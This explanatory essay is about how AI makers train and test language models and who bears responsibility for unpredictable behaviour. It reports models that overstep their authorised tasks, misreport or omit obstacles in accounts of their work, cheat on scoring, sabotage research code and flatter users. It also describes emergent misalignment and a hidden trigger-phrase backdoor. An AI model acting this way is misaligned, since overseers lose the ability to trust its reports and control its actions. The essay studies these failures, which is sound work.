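In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which reports a change of this kind. They fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 short exchanges. In each exchange, a user asks for help with some code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without saying so. The examples did not discuss ethics, politics or artificial intelligence.

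The team then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humanity and dangerous advice to a user who had only complained of boredom. On eight questions the team selected, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways that the model's makers had trained it to avoid. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the team fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably the better guide to how common the effect was.

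The researchers trained other copies of the model on altered examples to find out what had caused it:

| Training examples | Conduct on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaws undisclosed | Misaligned in about 20 per cent of answers to the eight questions |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No such effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user says it is for a class on computer security | No such effect |
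| Insecure code when the request contains a trigger phrase, secure code otherwise | Misaligned when the phrase is present, almost never without it |

The third row is the most informative because the code was the same as in the first, which shows that learning to write flawed code was not enough to produce the effect. The effect depended on whether the assistant was deceiving the person it was supposed to help. The fourth row shows that tests can miss the effect, since someone who did not know the phrase could question that model for weeks and find nothing wrong.

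Betley and colleagues had not been looking for the effect. Before publishing it, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the group, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising. The survey was informal, but it is useful evidence because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they would have expected an outcome.

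In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature in the fine-tuned models that had become more active after the training. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers. Their explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what such characters are like, and that the insecure code led it to answer as one of them. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offered a reason why the change spreads. They found that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than to be harmful on only one subject, and that the general solution is more stable.

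*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow training eroding the safety training a model received earlier. That may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a model that had never had safety training.

These explanations have already proved useful in practice. Wang and colleagues restored good conduct with a few hundred harmless examples. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely, for example by sabotaging research code. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. This remedy uses the same idea as the security class in Betley's experiment. Makers did not foresee emergent misalignment in 2025, but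 what they learned from it now helps them anticipate some similar effects.

### Training on examples and principles

Betley and colleagues produced bad conduct with the same means makers use to produce good conduct. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they taught GPT-3, a language model that only continued text, to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network learned to score answers in line with these rankings, and the training program adjusted the model to produce answers with higher scores. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

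The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of the human work with a list of written principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the makers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model, instead of people, also ranks answers for harmlessness by judging which of two better follows a principle.

A written principle is a little like the specification of a hand-written program, but a programmer can point to the lines that put a specification into effect, while training only makes answers that fit the principle more likely. Training works because a network applies what it learned from a few thousand examples to countless other requests. The drawback is that makers do not decide how far a lesson will extend, as emergent misalignment shows.

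These methods achieve a good deal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports changes throughout training, from the data used in the first stage to the way answers were graded later. OpenAI then ran the model on simulations of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures, but outside tests also suggest that makers' choices matter. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the company Gray Swan of how often models exploit a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies train highly capable models, so such a large difference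 probably comes from how they trained them.

### How makers find out whether it worked

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. The company therefore uses fixed sets of test cases, observes models at work, and has other AI systems search for ways to make a model misbehave. Each method misses something. Fixed tests cover only failures somebody has already thought of. Observation may miss rare failures, and the monitors it depends on can overlook things. The AI systems that search for misbehavior have caught models using other people's passwords and inventing replacements for lost records.

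Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. OpenAI reports that, surprisingly, models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often any of them would misbehave.

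OpenAI learned in 2025 that good test results can mislead. In April it updated GPT-4o, partly by rewarding answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Its tests and a trial with some users gave good results, though a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. After the release, the model flattered people and endorsed poor decisions, and the company withdrew the update within days.

In September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,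 said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. OpenAI had not established what caused the decline and still planned to investigate. Training for persistence might have weakened the limits, but that is a guess. OpenAI's engineers had chosen the data and the grading and knew what they had changed since the previous version, but they still learned how the model behaved by running it, and they did not then know why it behaved that way.

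The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. That precaution limits the harm a model can do during training without requiring anyone to predict its behavior.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the new model, which performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its conduct but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Faulty reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved 6.1, so it had at best partly solved that problem. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and thezvi infers that equal scores may therefore hide a decline in conduct. They may, but OpenAI's study of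 warnings shows that behaviour can also be worse in tests than in real use. Someone who knew how the model selects what to report would not have to guess whether it behaves better or worse in real use than in tests.

### Breeders and doctors

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares Olah's view that AI is grown more than designed, and that he describes its development as an experimental process that often surprises developers. Animal breeders have worked in a similar way for centuries, choosing which animals to mate and seeing what the offspring are like.

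Breeders even have something like a scaling law. The American animal scientist Jay Lush taught it in the 1930s, before anyone knew what genes were made of:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their flock, h² is the share of the variation that animals pass on to their young, and R is the expected improvement in the next generation. Suppose the sheep in a flock give 4 kg of wool on average and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 5 kg. If h² is 0.35, the lambs should grow up to give about 4.35 kg. The farmer can rely on this estimate without knowing how a sheep makes wool.

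Side effects are harder to foresee. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation. The foxes became friendly, and some also had floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. This looks much like emergent misalignment, though the outcome was better. But Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms where some of these traits already existed, so the comparison needs some care.

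Doctors have used drugs without knowing how they work, with both good and disastrous results. Anaesthetists have put patients to sleep with gases since the 1840s. Scientists still disagree about how the gases work, but anaesthetists know how much a patient needs and that older patients need less. Thalidomide also worked reliably as a sedative when a German company began to sell it in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, a use the makers had not tested, and some ten thousand children were born with malformed limbs or other injuries. Takumi Ito and colleagues identified the protein through which the drug does this damage only in 2010.

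The makers of language models understand a good part of training by Boon's practical standard of intelligibility. They know from experience which data and grading tend to produce which behaviour. This is causal knowledge, like a breeder's. Most people would say that an anaesthetist understands anaesthesia well enough to practise it, but not how the gas works, and the same distinction applies to these makers.

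It falls short in two respects. First, an anaesthetist relies on the results of millions of operations on bodies that hardly change from one generation to the next. A company replaces its model every few months, and experience with one version may not hold for the next. For example, GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its task than its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 was not good enough to release. Second, the test of deliberate change requires that nothing else change, and makers who know only their method of training have to search for side effects one by one. Knowing the procedure can help, as it did with the bracket circuit. Wang and colleagues' feature also sometimes became more active before their ordinary tests showed any misconduct.

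### Who answers for an unpredictable machine

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold programmers responsible for what a learning machine does when they cannot foresee it. He starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have some control over it. A manufacturer normally meets this condition because it can know how its product will behave if people use it properly. But a machine that learns can change its rules while it operates, so the programmer passes part of the control to the machine's surroundings and cannot predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concludes that the machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is, and society has to give up such machines or find a new way to deal with the gap.

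Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning after their makers hand them over. Makers of current language models mostly freeze the weights before release, so they can test the same system that customers will use. They still can't foresee every answer, but they have more control than he assumed.

Critics reply that whoever chooses to release something unpredictable is responsible for that choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but we still hold the driver responsible for getting into the car. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2006 that the law often makes people liable for things they do not fully control, such as animals they own. English courts have held since the 1860s that someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land must pay if it escapes. The rule comes from a case in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine,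 and he had to pay although he had not been careless himself.

Matthias could answer that this settles who pays but not who deserves blame. A maker deserves blame only if it had some reason to expect harm, though it need not have expected the particular act. OpenAI could not have predicted which customer's instructions GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep, or when. But it knew from its tests that the model was prone to overstep them, and if it had released the model anyway, it could hardly have excused itself by saying that it did not foresee the individual case.

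Emergent misalignment makes blame harder to assign. Suppose a firm had fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code in 2024, checked its programming and sold it, and the chatbot had then told a bored teenager to take an overdose. The effect astonished researchers a year later, so it would be harsh to blame the firm for not predicting it. One could still blame the firm for selling the chatbot without first asking it a few ordinary questions. A firm that did the same today would have no excuse, because the effect is now well known.

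Makers' ignorance therefore gives them a duty to test more thoroughly, release a model to few people at first and keep watching it. Even if a maker does all this, the model can cause a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Legislators can still decide who pays for that harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale.
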